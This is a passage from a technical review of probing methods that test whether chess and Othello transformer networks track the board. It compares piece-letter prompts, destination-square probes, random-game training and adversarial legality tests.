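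With 15,000 games, the always-annotated network already reached 99.2 percent, 7.9 points ahead of the RAP network. One explanation is that the letters in its test prefixes spare it much of the work of tracking pieces. Another is that it had more practice, since it saw a letter before every training move and the RAP network saw one before only a quarter of them. With 50,000 games, the RAP network saw about as many letters as 12,500 fully annotated games contain, and it reached 98.2 percent. Lack of practice may therefore explain much of the gap at 15,000 games, although the larger training set also gave the RAP network more than three times as many games to learn from.

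By 200,000 training games the gap had disappeared, and the RAP network located pieces from bare squares about as reliably as the always-annotated network did with every moving piece labelled. The RAP network made no errors for the played type and four for the other type, while the always-annotated network made one and three.

### The two probes in one network

The RAP network can also answer the destination-square question, because most of its training moves have no letter. This makes it possible to compare both probes in a single network with the same parameters. Setting the RAP scores against the plain UCI network's destination scores would be less informative, because adding letters also changes how well a network predicts moves. The legal-move accuracies at 200,000 training games, in percent, are:

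| Question | Piece or type that moved next | Another piece or type | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it now? | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Where will it go? | 97.0 | 93.1 | 3.9 |

The current-square probe's errors rise from 0 to 4, and the destination-square probe's from 30 to 69. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95 percent interval for the destination-square probe's 3.9-point drop in accuracy is about 2.0 to 5.8 points. That drop is 3.5 points larger than the current-square probe's, with an interval of about 1.6 to 5.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

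The network's current-square accuracy hardly changed, though it should have fallen noticeably if the network often misplaced pieces that were not about to move. Most of the 39 additional destination errors therefore probably have a cause other than a wrong location for the piece. The plain UCI network's errors fit this explanation, since that network also rarely predicted a move of the wrong type for the piece, and its errors mostly involved blocked paths and kings left in check.

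The current-square question may be more lenient than the destination question. The destination prompt names a particular piece by its square, while the prompt N accepts either knight, so the network could answer with whichever knight it tracks better. R-Precision largely corrects for this, because a full score requires every movable piece of the type to be among the top answers. The RAP network's R-Precision was 100.0 percent for the played type and 99.5 percent for the other type, compared with 86.1 and 83.9 percent on the destination-square probe.

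The destination errors still cannot all be attributed to move preference. The current-square probe covers only the non-pawn pieces of the side to move, but a black piece or a pawn can also block a path or give check. Small errors also add up when an answer depends on many squares. If a network misplaced each relevant piece 0.4 percent of the time, independently, and every such mistake made its answer illegal, 18 relevant pieces would produce an error rate of about 7 percent, close to the 6.9 percent in the table. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because many misplaced pieces do not change whether a move is legal. Accumulated errors also explain less well why the errors more than doubled for another piece, since the board after a given prefix is the same whichever piece the prompt names. However, pieces that stay put may have less room to move, and their legal moves may depend on more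 of the surrounding squares.

The comparison therefore narrows down the possible causes. The 2021 results make it unlikely that the network is misplacing the moving side's own pieces, but it could still be misplacing pawns or enemy pieces, failing to apply the rules to a position it has right, or favouring a move that would be legal only on an incorrect version of the board.

### Later work

Later researchers appear to have made little use of current-square prompts in chess. They have used destination-square prompts more. BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, includes a chess task that gives a UCI game that stops partway through a move and asks for the destination square. *ChessGPT* (2023), a project that trained language models for chess, includes this task in its evaluation. In the example *ChessGPT* gives, the game stops after d8, the square of Black's queen, and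 the task accepts any of four destination squares.

The closest extension of RAP is *Baked-in State Probing* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022), in which the same four researchers worked with Alchemy, a set of short texts about pouring, mixing and throwing out coloured liquids in beakers. They fine-tuned BART, an existing language model, to predict the next sentence, and in a random share of the training examples they put a description of all the beakers before that sentence. A special token marked the start of each description. After training, they could prompt the model with this token to describe the beakers, much as N prompts a RAP network for a knight's square. They masked the special tokens when calculating perplexity.

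With this training, the model gave the correct contents for 90.1 percent of individual beakers, but it got every beaker right in only 49.3 percent of cases because small errors add up. Training the model on descriptions and next sentences as separate targets raised these figures to 92.2 and 57.8 percent. However, the model's preferred next sentence was possible, given what was in the beakers, in 70 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent under the first method. This test had only 100 cases, so the difference may be chance. Still, how well a model answers direct questions about a situation need not match how well it uses that information in ordinary prediction.

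In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) reversed the question by naming a square and asking which type of piece was on it. In the running example, the answer to the prompt f1 would be B. This removes the choice between two bishops, because each square holds at most one piece. A fine-tuned GPT-2 model answered 98.5 percent of questions correctly after up to 80 moves, the lengths it had seen in training, but only 82.9 percent after longer sequences.

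The researchers then trained the model to write the piece letter into each move as it read the game. Accuracy on the longer sequences rose to 94.8 percent. Annotations of this kind helped much less with predicting the square a piece actually moved to, raising accuracy on longer sequences from 39.8 to 41.8 percent. Better information about piece types evidently did little to help identify the player's choice.

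The method may not have spread because researchers have to know what they want to ask before they train the model, a drawback that *Baked-in State Probing* acknowledges. A network trained on plain UCI games cannot answer a piece-letter prompt. A classifier, however, can read activations from almost any network, and Balogh and Jelasity used one in 2026.

Some newer models already use a suitable notation, chosen for other purposes. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write each move as four tokens: the piece, its current square, its destination, and a flag for special cases such as castling or check. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games in this format to study how initial training affects later reinforcement learning, and measured performance on chess puzzles. An experimenter could end the input to such a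 model after a piece token and read off its prediction of a current square, without further training. This test would be closer to the always-annotated version than to RAP, because the earlier moves would also name their pieces. The check flags would reveal still more about the position.

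## What the current-square question still leaves mixed

During RAP training, a piece letter always comes just before a move. The network therefore learns that R means "a rook is about to leave this square", which is narrower than "a rook stands on this square". So the rules of chess and the network's move preferences can still affect the answer. RAP training also changes the network that the experimenter wants to measure.

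### A rook that does not count

In the running example, the prompt R has only one correct answer, h1, because a knight and a pawn block White's other rook on a1. A network that answers a1 has correctly located a white rook, but the answer counts as an error. Toshniwal and colleagues use this position in a footnote to acknowledge that the task sometimes also tests knowledge of the rules.

The answer a1 could mean that the network has not learned that rooks cannot jump. It could also mean that the network has misplaced the a-pawn, say on a4, which would free the rook.

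The restriction is tighter when the player's king is in check, because only moves that end the check are legal. To answer R correctly, the network then has to find the rooks, the king and the attacking piece, and determine which rook can capture the attacker or block its path. The side to move was in check in at least 53 of the 1,000 test positions, based on the counts that Toshniwal and colleagues give for the destination-square probe, which used the same prefixes.

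This problem can only make the networks look worse at locating pieces than they are. The RAP network trained on 200,000 games made almost no errors, so the problem had little effect on its score. The network trained on 15,000 games made many more, and some of its wrong answers may be squares that held the right type of piece but one that could not move. The number is unknown because the published error analysis covers only destination squares. The network's 91.3 percent legal-move accuracy for the played type is therefore a lower limit on how often it answered with a square that held the right type of piece.

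### Choosing between two bishops

For the prompt B, exact-move accuracy accepts only the bishop that White moved. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the difference between this score and legal-move accuracy to strategy, not board tracking. These are the exact-move accuracies, in percent:

| Training games | RAP | Always annotated |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| 50,000 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| 200,000 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
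| Random choice among the correct squares | 86.0 | 86.0 |

The always-annotated network shows most clearly that finding a piece and predicting the player's choice are different abilities. Trained on 15,000 games, it already found pieces almost perfectly, but its exact-move accuracy was barely better than a random choice. With more games, it got better at predicting which piece the player chose, although it had almost no room left to improve at finding pieces.

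After training on 200,000 games, the RAP network named a different piece from the one moved in the game in 82 of 1,000 cases. Its legal-move accuracy was 100.0 percent, so each of those answers was another piece of the same type that could have moved. About 280 prompts had two legal answers, again assuming that none had more. The network chose the piece moved in the game in about 198 of them, or 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

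The two probes have very different random baselines, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. One option is the share of the available gain over chance:

share = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance).

For the current-square probe, this is (91.8 − 86.0) / (100 − 86.0), or about 41 percent. For the same network's destination-square predictions, it is (54.7 − 19.6) / (100 − 19.6), or about 44 percent. With 1,000 prompts for each probe, the difference is well within sampling error.

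When the player has a choice, the network predicts the decision about equally well in both probes. The current-square question leaves much less to decide, so preference can account for at most 14 percentage points of exact-move accuracy there, compared with about 80 points for destinations.

### How preference can reach the legality score

Scoring by legality removes the penalty for choosing the "wrong" bishop, but preference can still affect the score when the network is unsure of the board. Suppose the network is certain that White has a knight on b1, but gives 60 percent weight to a board with the other knight on h3 and 40 percent to the true board, where that knight is on f3. The table shows two invented sets of preferences for the prompt N.

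| Predicted square | Other knight moves 90 percent of the time | Either knight is equally likely to move |
|---|---|---|
| h3 (wrong) | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| f3 (correct) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| b1 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The network's representation of the board is the same in both columns, but its top answer is wrong in one and right in the other. R-Precision is 50 percent in both, because exactly one of the top two squares holds a knight. R-Precision is therefore the safer score when more than one piece of a type can move.

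Preference can matter even when there is only one piece of the requested type. In training, the letter Q shows that the queen is about to move, which makes boards on which the queen is likely to move more probable. For a piece type t, a network that fits its training games well would adjust its weights to

P(b | prefix, t) = P(b | prefix) × P(t | b) / Σ_b′ P(b′ | prefix) × P(t | b′).

In the earlier queen example, d3 had a weight of 70 percent and c2 had 30 percent, and the queen was equally likely to move on both boards. Suppose instead that an enemy piece attacks the queen on c2, so the network gives a queen move a probability of 90 percent there and 20 percent on d3. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a queen move gives 0.27 for c2 and 0.14 for d3, so after the prompt Q the probability of c2 is about 66 percent. The network would output c2 even though it gave d3 more than twice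 the weight before the prompt.

Neither effect can have hurt the largest RAP network's results much, because it almost never gave an illegal answer. Both effects matter more for weaker networks and for positions that are harder to track.

### Most of the board goes untested

The researchers used five letters, one for each piece type except pawns. In the running position, these letters can test only seven of the 32 pieces: White's king, queen, two bishops, two knights and the rook on h1. No correct answer involves the other white rook, White's eight pawns, the 16 black pieces or the 32 empty squares. The letters also don't test castling rights or en passant status. By contrast, Walker and Lyons train models to predict the complete state after every move.

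The five letters would not reveal the misplaced d-pawn from the earlier example. The same seven pieces can move whether the pawn is on d4 or d3, so each letter has the same correct answers on both boards. Adding the prompt P might not reveal the mistake either, because six white pawns can move in the true position and the network could output the square of any of the other five.

The tests also include many king and queen prompts. A king prompt always has only one correct answer, and a queen prompt normally does, because a second queen requires a promotion. These prompts make up 334 of the 1,000 cases in the played-type variant and 516 in the other-type variant. Preference has less influence on them, but more than half of the other-type variant tests only these two pieces.

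A king may also be fairly easy to find without tracking the game. After White castles kingside, the king stands on g1 and often stays there for many moves. A network that answered g1 whenever White was to move might do quite well. The 86.0 percent baseline does not measure how well this strategy would do, because it already assumes knowledge of the correct squares. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that chess allows counterfactual queries, since a program can compute the true position after any altered game. An experimenter could therefore alter a game to put the king on an unusual square and check that the network's answer changes to that square.

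### The letters change the network

The most serious objection for small training sets is that RAP training improves the ability that the probe measures. This table compares the errors that the plain UCI and RAP networks make, out of 1,000 played-piece prompts, on the destination-square probe, which both can answer.

| Training games | Network | Wrong piece type | Blocked path | King left in check | Perplexity |
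|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Plain UCI | 168 | 48 | 40 | 23.6 |
| 15,000 | RAP | 20 | 58 | 38 | 15.9 |
| 50,000 | Plain UCI | 16 | 30 | 25 | 11.6 |
| 50,000 | RAP | 3 | 30 | 18 | 10.4 |
| 200,000 | Plain UCI | 1 | 10 | 12 | 7.7 |
| 200,000 | RAP | 0 | 19 | 11 | 7.4 |

With 15,000 games, RAP cut wrong-piece-type errors from 168 to 20 and raised legal-move accuracy from 74.0 to 88.4 percent. It did not reduce blocked-path errors and barely changed king-in-check errors. The network seems to have learned from the letters which piece stands where, but not much about clear paths or safe kings. Toshniwal and colleagues present this as a benefit of RAP, and it is one for building a better chess model. But the current-square score then describes a network that had extra training in locating pieces, and the plain network trained on the same games was clearly worse at this.

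The size of the effect also depends on the type of network. The researchers tested an LSTM, an older design that keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of looking back at every token. With 15,000 games, its legal-move accuracy was almost the same with RAP (59.5 percent) as without it (60.2 percent). No single correction could therefore turn a RAP score into an estimate for a plain network.

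A defender of the probe can reply that the two networks converge with more training data. At 200,000 games, the plain network makes one wrong-piece-type error and the RAP network makes none. Based on the perplexities in the table, RAP lowered the average loss per move by about 0.39 at 15,000 games, 0.11 at 50,000 and 0.04 at 200,000. By then the plain network has learned nearly everything about piece types that it could have learned from the letters.

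This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary games. It is less certain that the networks would also agree in unusual positions.

Balogh and Jelasity provide some evidence on this from a different kind of board training, in which they trained networks to output the board alongside the next token. They judged the overall effect on legal play to be negligible. But when their Lichess network played against random moves, board training lowered the share of games with an invalid prediction by about 3 percentage points after familiar openings and by about 15 points after openings of 60 random moves. So board training can still matter when the training set is very large, and a test on familiar positions may show only a small part of the difference.

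### Stricter versions of the question

Several changes would reduce these problems. They are proposals for chess, except where a source has tried something similar.

The easiest option is to *accept every square that holds the requested piece*, so that both a1 and h1 count for R. This requires no new training, but it only removes the penalty for naming a1. Training still doesn't teach the network to predict a1, because the rook there is trapped, and in the training games R only comes before the square of a rook that can move. A low rank for a1 would therefore not show that the network had lost track of the rook.

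An experimenter could also test the existing RAP networks on the opponent's pieces by adding one legal move to the prefix. In the running example, adding f1b5 makes it Black's turn, and the network should then complete the prompt N with c6 or g8. This would test knowledge of both colours' pieces in nearly the same position, although the answers would still depend on which black pieces could move.

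A more thorough remedy is *a separate query symbol that never precedes a move*. The symbol would name a colour and a piece type, and the training answer would be a random square among all those that hold such a piece. If the questions came at random points in the games, the ideal answer would be

P(s | prefix, q) = Σ_b P(b | prefix) × H(s, b) / n(b),

where q is the query, H is 1 if the requested piece stands on square s of board b and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of such pieces on that board. Neither the rules nor the move preferences appear in this formula. Naming a square and asking what stands there, with "empty" as a possible answer, would extend the method to the whole board.

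The network would still learn about the board from the questions. Toshniwal tested a version of this design in the beaker experiment, using descriptions and next sentences as separate training targets. Without the descriptions, the model's preferred next sentence was possible in 48 of 100 cases, about the same as random choice. With them, it was possible in 70. A separate symbol distinguishes the question from the prediction of what comes next, but the added training can still change that prediction.

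To avoid this, the experimenter could teach the symbol after training, with the model's weights frozen. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) did this for ordinary language in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They added a new word to a language model and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. One such word made the model much more likely to follow instructions about answer length. Because nothing else in the model changes, its output stays the same whenever the new word is absent.

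In a network of the 2021 design, each new symbol would add 768 adjustable numbers to about 85 million fixed ones. Twelve symbols, one for each type of piece in each colour, would need 9,216. A linear probe that reads all 64 squares has roughly 640,000 weights, so the symbols would have far less capacity to learn the answers by themselves. But they might also be too weak to redirect a network trained only to predict moves, so a failure would not prove that the network lacked the information. Even if the method worked, the frozen network's answers might still favour pieces it predicted would move.

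A chess experiment with a learned question would also need controls like those in *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022). That study kept GPT-2 frozen and trained a prefix, a series of artificial tokens placed before the text, to make the model label words by their part of speech. The accuracy was 94.3 percent with the real model and 13.1 percent with a randomly initialised one, barely above the 12.6 percent for always giving the most common label. This suggests that the prefix drew on information that GPT-2 already had. But when each word was given an arbitrary label instead, the prefix still reached 74.5 percent with the real model. A learned prompt can therefore succeed with a frozen model even on a task that the model had not learned.

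The closest test in chess is in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). They joined a strong chess network to a small language model, froze both, and trained only the embeddings of new tokens for squares and pieces and the connection between the two models. For some questions, the combined model had to list every square that holds a given piece, for either side and whether or not the piece can move. It correctly answered 99.97 percent of questions about what was on the current board, compared with 98.97 percent of questions about legal moves, captures and checks.

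After up to eight further moves, these figures were 99.97 and 96.07 percent. Separate questions about the position and the rules showed that only the answers about the rules had become less accurate, which a single prompt such as R cannot show. However, the chess network received the starting position as FEN, so the model had at most eight moves to track. The connection also had about 470 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the chess network, and could itself have learned a good deal during training.

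In all these designs, a correct answer does not show that the network had the information ready before the question came. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied language models that read about objects going in and out of boxes. Just before the model answered, simple classifiers could read the contents of the box in question from the model's activations with nearly 90 percent accuracy, but their accuracy for the contents of all the boxes was below 30 percent. The models seemed to gather the relevant information only once the question identified the box.

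These texts name every object, which may make looking back easier than in chess, so chess networks may work differently. If they work the same way, the prompt N could cause a network to determine where the knights are, while the prompt f1 would not. A high current-square score would then show that the network can locate its knights when prompted with N, but not that it uses their locations when it predicts a bishop's move.

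| Design | Status | Do rules still enter? | Does preference still enter? | Does altered training still enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination-square probe on plain UCI | Run in chess | Yes | Yes, strongly | No |
| Current-square probe with RAP | Run in chess | Yes, only movable pieces count | Yes, but much less | Yes |
| RAP, accepting every square that holds the piece | Proposal | Less, but training still favours movable pieces | Yes | Yes |
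| RAP, with one added move to reach the opponent's pieces | Proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate query symbol, taught during training | Proposal in chess; Toshniwal ran a version with text | Not through the training target | Not through the training target | Yes |
| Separate query symbol, taught afterwards with frozen weights | Proposal in chess; Hewitt and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran related tests with language | Possibly, through the frozen network's habits | Possibly, through the frozen network's habits | Not in the model, but the symbol itself can learn |
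| Frozen networks with a trained connection | Bhaskar and colleagues ran it with the position supplied | Not in questions about piece locations | Not in questions about piece locations | Not in the frozen networks, but the connection can learn |

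## Taking strategy out of the training games or the training target

The current-square probe weakens the influence of move preference by changing the question. Other experiments keep the usual question, which move comes next, but give the model no preferences to learn. Some researchers train the model on games whose moves are picked at random from the legal ones. Others use games between real players but train the model to spread its probability over all the legal moves instead of predicting the player's choice. If such a model ranks an illegal move first, the reason can't be that it learned to treat the legal moves as bad.

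In the formula for destination squares, the preference weight w is now the same for every move. If the piece on s has n(b, s) legal moves on board b, the prediction becomes

P(d | prefix, s) = Σ_b P(b | prefix) × L(d, b, s) / n(b, s).

Only the board weights and the rules are left. The experimenter also knows the full probability distribution the model should predict. In the running example, a perfect model would give each of the bishop's five legal squares a probability of 0.2.

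A legality score uses only part of this knowledge. The earlier model gives 30 percent weight to a board with White's pawn on d3 instead of d4, where the bishop can go only to e2. Without preferences, it gives e2 a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44 and the other four squares 0.14 each. Its top five answers are all legal, so legal-move accuracy and R-Precision are perfect, and only the uneven probabilities reveal the misplaced pawn. Removing strategy prevents one cause of illegal predictions, but it doesn't make every board error visible in a legality score.

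### Random and human games of Othello

An influential experiment of this kind uses Othello, a simpler game than chess, played on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs on the board, so it has at most 60 moves.

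Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained two copies of an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves, with one token for each square that starts empty. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and the other on four fifths of a set of about 140,000 human championship games. On games held back from training, the top prediction was illegal in 0.01 percent of positions for the random-trained network and 5.17 percent for the human-trained one, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

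The researchers also checked whether the network trained on random games had memorised them. They chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of the game tree), and trained a new network on 20 million games that began with the other three. Only 0.02 percent of the new network's predictions were illegal on sequences it had never seen.

The random-trained network had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from as the human-trained one, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show that random games teach the rules and human games teach strategy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) provides figures that separate the type of game from the number of games. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on different numbers of games from the same two collections. The table shows the percentage of top predictions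 that were illegal for a GPT-2 network trained from scratch.

| Training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8 | 49.2 |
| 20,000 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| All human games, about 120,000 | 5.6 | |
| 200,000 | | 13.6 |
| 2 million | | 10.4 |
| All random games, over 20 million | | under 0.1 |

With 20,000 training games, the network trained on random play made more illegal predictions than the one trained on human games, and the same was true of the other six types of model. Even 200,000 random games gave a higher error rate than 120,000 human ones. The low error rate in the 2022 study is therefore due in large part to the size of the training set.

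Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on its own kind of game, and human games are more predictable, so this result doesn't show that human games teach the rules better. A model that has learned which moves players usually make will often predict a legal one without determining exactly which squares are allowed. A model trained on random games has no usual moves to rely on, so its score is a stricter measure of how well it has learned which moves are legal.

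With enough random games, ordinary next-token training produces something close to the ideal prediction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network learns an even distribution over the legal moves. However, in *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the random-trained network gives to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. A network can thus rank a legal move first almost every time and still give noticeable probability to illegal ones.

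### Making every legal move a correct answer

Balogh and Jelasity applied both methods to chess and compared them in 24 networks. They used six training sets. Three contain random legal games, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games respectively. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from Millionbase, about 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength, and about 16 million human games from Lichess. No game in any set is longer than 150 moves, counting each side's turn as one.

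They trained four networks on each set. One learned by ordinary next-token prediction, and another learned from an even target, which a chess program can compute for every position. The other two combined these targets with the board training described earlier.

The even target responds to Balogh and Jelasity's argument that next-token training on good games doesn't let a model tell illegal moves from bad ones. Game records do contain a difference, since players occasionally make bad moves and never illegal ones, but it has very little effect on the training loss. In the running example, suppose players who move the bishop from f1 choose the losing square a6 once in 10,000 times, and a model gives a6 a probability of only 1 in 100,000, with its other probabilities in proportion. This mistake raises the average loss by about 0.00014. If all five legal squares are equally common and the model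 underrates a6 by the same factor of ten, the loss rises by about 0.30, roughly two thousand times as much. Training on random play or an even target therefore penalizes a network much more for failing to learn that a6 is legal.

The even target is defined one token at a time. At the start of a move, it gives the same probability to every square that holds a movable piece. The running position has 13 such squares, so f1 gets 1/13, or 7.7 percent. After f1, each of the bishop's five destinations gets 20 percent. If a pawn is being promoted, each of the four possible new pieces gets 25 percent.

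This target is even over pieces and then over each piece's destinations, which differs slightly from an even choice among all legal moves. White has 36 legal moves here, five of them with this bishop, so an even choice among moves would pick the bishop 13.9 percent of the time. The rook on h1 has only one legal move, which gets 7.7 percent under this target and 2.8 percent under an even choice among moves. Neither target depends on whether a move is good.

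The networks' legal-move accuracy on 10,000 unseen games somewhat supports the argument. These percentages exclude the networks that also learned to output the board.

| Training games | Next-token target | Even target |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34 | 95.39 |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14 | 98.62 |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86 | 99.85 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.40 | 96.71 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77 | 99.91 |
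| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85 | 99.98 |

The even target helps on all three sets of human or engine games but on none of the sets of random games, which contain no strategy to remove. For the Lichess network, it cuts illegal moves from about 15 to 2 per 10,000.

The two sets of 500,000 games also allow a comparison at equal size, which the 2022 Othello study lacked. With the next-token target, the networks trained on random games and on Millionbase games score almost the same, at 96.34 and 96.40 percent. In both chess and Othello, the number of games affects this score far more than whether the players were trying to win.

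### Searching for a position that breaks the model

Across all four training methods, the networks trained on the three largest sets reach between 99.75 and 99.98 percent. Balogh and Jelasity doubt that such scores show that a model has learned the rules, and they apply a stricter standard called *soundness*. Let s be any legal sequence of moves, W(s) the set of legal ways to continue it, and m(s) the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

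m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s that has at least one continuation.

A single illegal move shows that a model is unsound. A sound model can prefer some moves and ignore most legal ones, as long as the moves it chooses are legal. But they must be legal after every sequence that the rules allow, including games that no sensible player would produce.

Nobody can check all these sequences, so the researchers built opponents to look for failures. Each test game starts with ten moves from the model's training games. The opponent then plays only legal moves as White, and the model always plays its most probable continuation as Black. The model fails if it makes an illegal move or signals the end of a game that is not over.

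The simplest opponent moves at random. Others choose the legal move to which the model assigns the highest or lowest probability, or the one that causes the most errors in a classifier that reads the board from the model's activations. The strongest opponent looks one move ahead and picks the legal move after which the model assigns the highest probability to any single illegal reply. A variant instead maximizes the total probability of all illegal replies.

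The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which each network failed against the random opponent and against this variant.

| Training games | Random opponent, next-token target | Random opponent, even target | Error-seeking variant, next-token target | Error-seeking variant, even target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random, 2 million | 85.4 | 93.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
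| Random, 10 million | 67.3 | 87.4 | 99.4 | 96.7 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 82.3 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 14.9 | 91.3 | 64.4 | 98.5 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 10.7 | 91.4 | 48.1 | 95.1 |

None of the 24 networks is sound, even though they score highly on ordinary games, because small error rates add up over a whole game. If 99.85 percent of predicted moves are legal and errors are independent, about one 70-move game in ten would contain an illegal prediction. The error-seeking opponent makes errors more likely by steering towards the positions where the model is weakest.

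Taking strategy out of training removes one explanation for an illegal move, but it still doesn't show whether the model lost track of the board or misapplied the rules. Balogh and Jelasity sort illegal moves into seven types and consider only two to be clear evidence of a wrong board: moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The most common types, which include choosing a piece that has no legal move and jumping over another piece, could have either cause.

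### Why the even target fails more often in the end

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the even target is the better way to teach the rules, but the table seems to contradict this. Against the random opponent, the Lichess network fails in 10.7 percent of games when trained on the next-token target and 91.4 percent when trained on the even target.

The timing of the failures explains this result. The researchers plot the share of failed games move by move, and many of the curves rise sharply once a game passes 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. This is especially true for even-target networks with large training sets. The final percentages combine the failures before this point with the sharp rise after it.

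Against the random opponent, the two Lichess networks' games also differ in length, averaging 50.4 moves after the opening with the next-token target and 131.7 with the even target. Since the next-token network fails in only about a tenth of its games, most of its short games must have ended properly, probably because a network that imitates human players soon checkmates an opponent that moves at random. The even target doesn't favour checkmate over any other legal move, so games with that network run on towards the 150-move limit. The early finishes therefore hide a weakness in the next-token network that usually has time to appear in the even-target network's longer games.

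Balogh and Jelasity cite the longer games as a sign of resilience, but their averages include games that ended without any error, which weakens the comparison. The networks trained on random games give a fairer test. The two trained on 10 million games fail almost every time against the original error-seeking opponent, so the length of their games shows how long they played before failing. The network with the next-token target averaged 51.5 moves, and the one with the even target averaged 81.4. With 500,000 random games, the even target did slightly worse, at 18.7 moves against 20.9, so its advantage seems to depend on having enough data.

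The collapse is hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity take it as evidence that the networks don't rely on an abstract board state, since the rules are the same at move 160 as at move 140. But GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each place in its input, and the numbers for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. This could disrupt the output of a network that had tracked the board well up to then. The researchers also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes input position differently. These networks still had a marked bias towards the 150-move length, but they could make some legal moves beyond it, particularly with the even target. The researchers suspect that the position encoding is responsible, so at least part of the collapse may have little to do with chess.

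### Random openings and random sequences

The next-token Lichess network has the best record against both opponents in the table, but random openings make it much less reliable, as its results against the random opponent showed. The original error-seeking opponent succeeded in about 39 percent of games that began with moves from the training set, but in 66.7 percent after 20 random moves, 78.5 percent after 40, and 86.4 percent after 60.

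Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that the network's errors stay hidden because its moves lead to familiar positions. This depends on the network giving high probability to only a few moves. A model that spreads its probability over all legal moves reaches less familiar positions, which are a harder test.

The results with another opponent fit this account. When White plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability, the failure rate falls from 28.7 percent with familiar openings to 20.3 percent after 20 random moves, and rises to only 35.1 percent after 60. Random openings increase failures most when the opponent also keeps the game away from ordinary play.

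Preference can affect even this test, through the end-of-game symbol. About 70 percent of the Lichess games end early, usually just after a player makes a serious mistake, for example by resignation. A model that predicts the end after such a mistake may be forecasting human behaviour well, but the test counts the prediction as a rule violation. When games start from familiar openings and White plays the network's top-ranked moves, false endings are about seven times as common as illegal moves. Positions after 60 random moves are often badly lopsided, so some of the extra failures there may also be predicted resignations.

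The failure rates also give no sign that random training makes a chess network safer in strange positions. The network trained on 10 million random games fails in 67.3 percent of games against the random opponent, compared with 49.5 percent for the Lichess network after 60 random moves. The random-trained network's games do leave more time for errors, because the opponent takes over after only 10 moves.

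*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test, in which networks trained on real games are given sequences of random legal moves. The networks only have to predict the next move, and their predictions don't affect the rest of the sequence.

For Othello, Rohekar and colleagues tested the network that Li and colleagues trained on human games. Its top prediction was legal 95 percent of the time on average, but only 88 percent after 15 moves. Accuracy was below average between moves 10 and 30 and higher at the beginning and end. They suggest that the network may have memorised patterns for the opening, when there are few legal moves. For chess, they tested a network from Toshniwal and colleagues on sequences of 10 to 40 moves. Its accuracy fell steadily as the sequences got longer.

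The Othello average is surprisingly close to the result on human games, where the same network's top prediction was legal 94.8 percent of the time. Random moves therefore did not make its individual predictions much worse overall. What matters more is who chooses the path through the game, as an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in 2024 shows. They let the two Othello networks generate whole games, but replaced some of the moves with other legal moves chosen at random. This is the percentage of games without an illegal move:

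| Share of moves replaced | Human-trained network | Random-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1 percent | 66 | 99 |
| 10 percent | 5 | 97 |
| 25 percent | 1 | 97 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 99 |

With 1 percent of moves replaced, fewer than half of the games should contain any replacement, yet a third of the human-trained network's games included an illegal move. With 10 percent replaced, only one game in twenty stayed legal. An accuracy of 95 percent per move would produce about the same result over 60 moves, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. But a network with that accuracy should almost never achieve the perfect score that this one did without replacements. The network's own choices may keep it in positions where its predictions are reliable, as Balogh and Jelasity propose for chess. However, a network that always plays its top move may also produce very similar games, so the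 perfect score could reflect only a narrow range of positions.

Vafa and colleagues also compared pairs of openings that lead to the same Othello board. A model that depends only on the board should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 on this test, and the network trained on human games scored 0.00.

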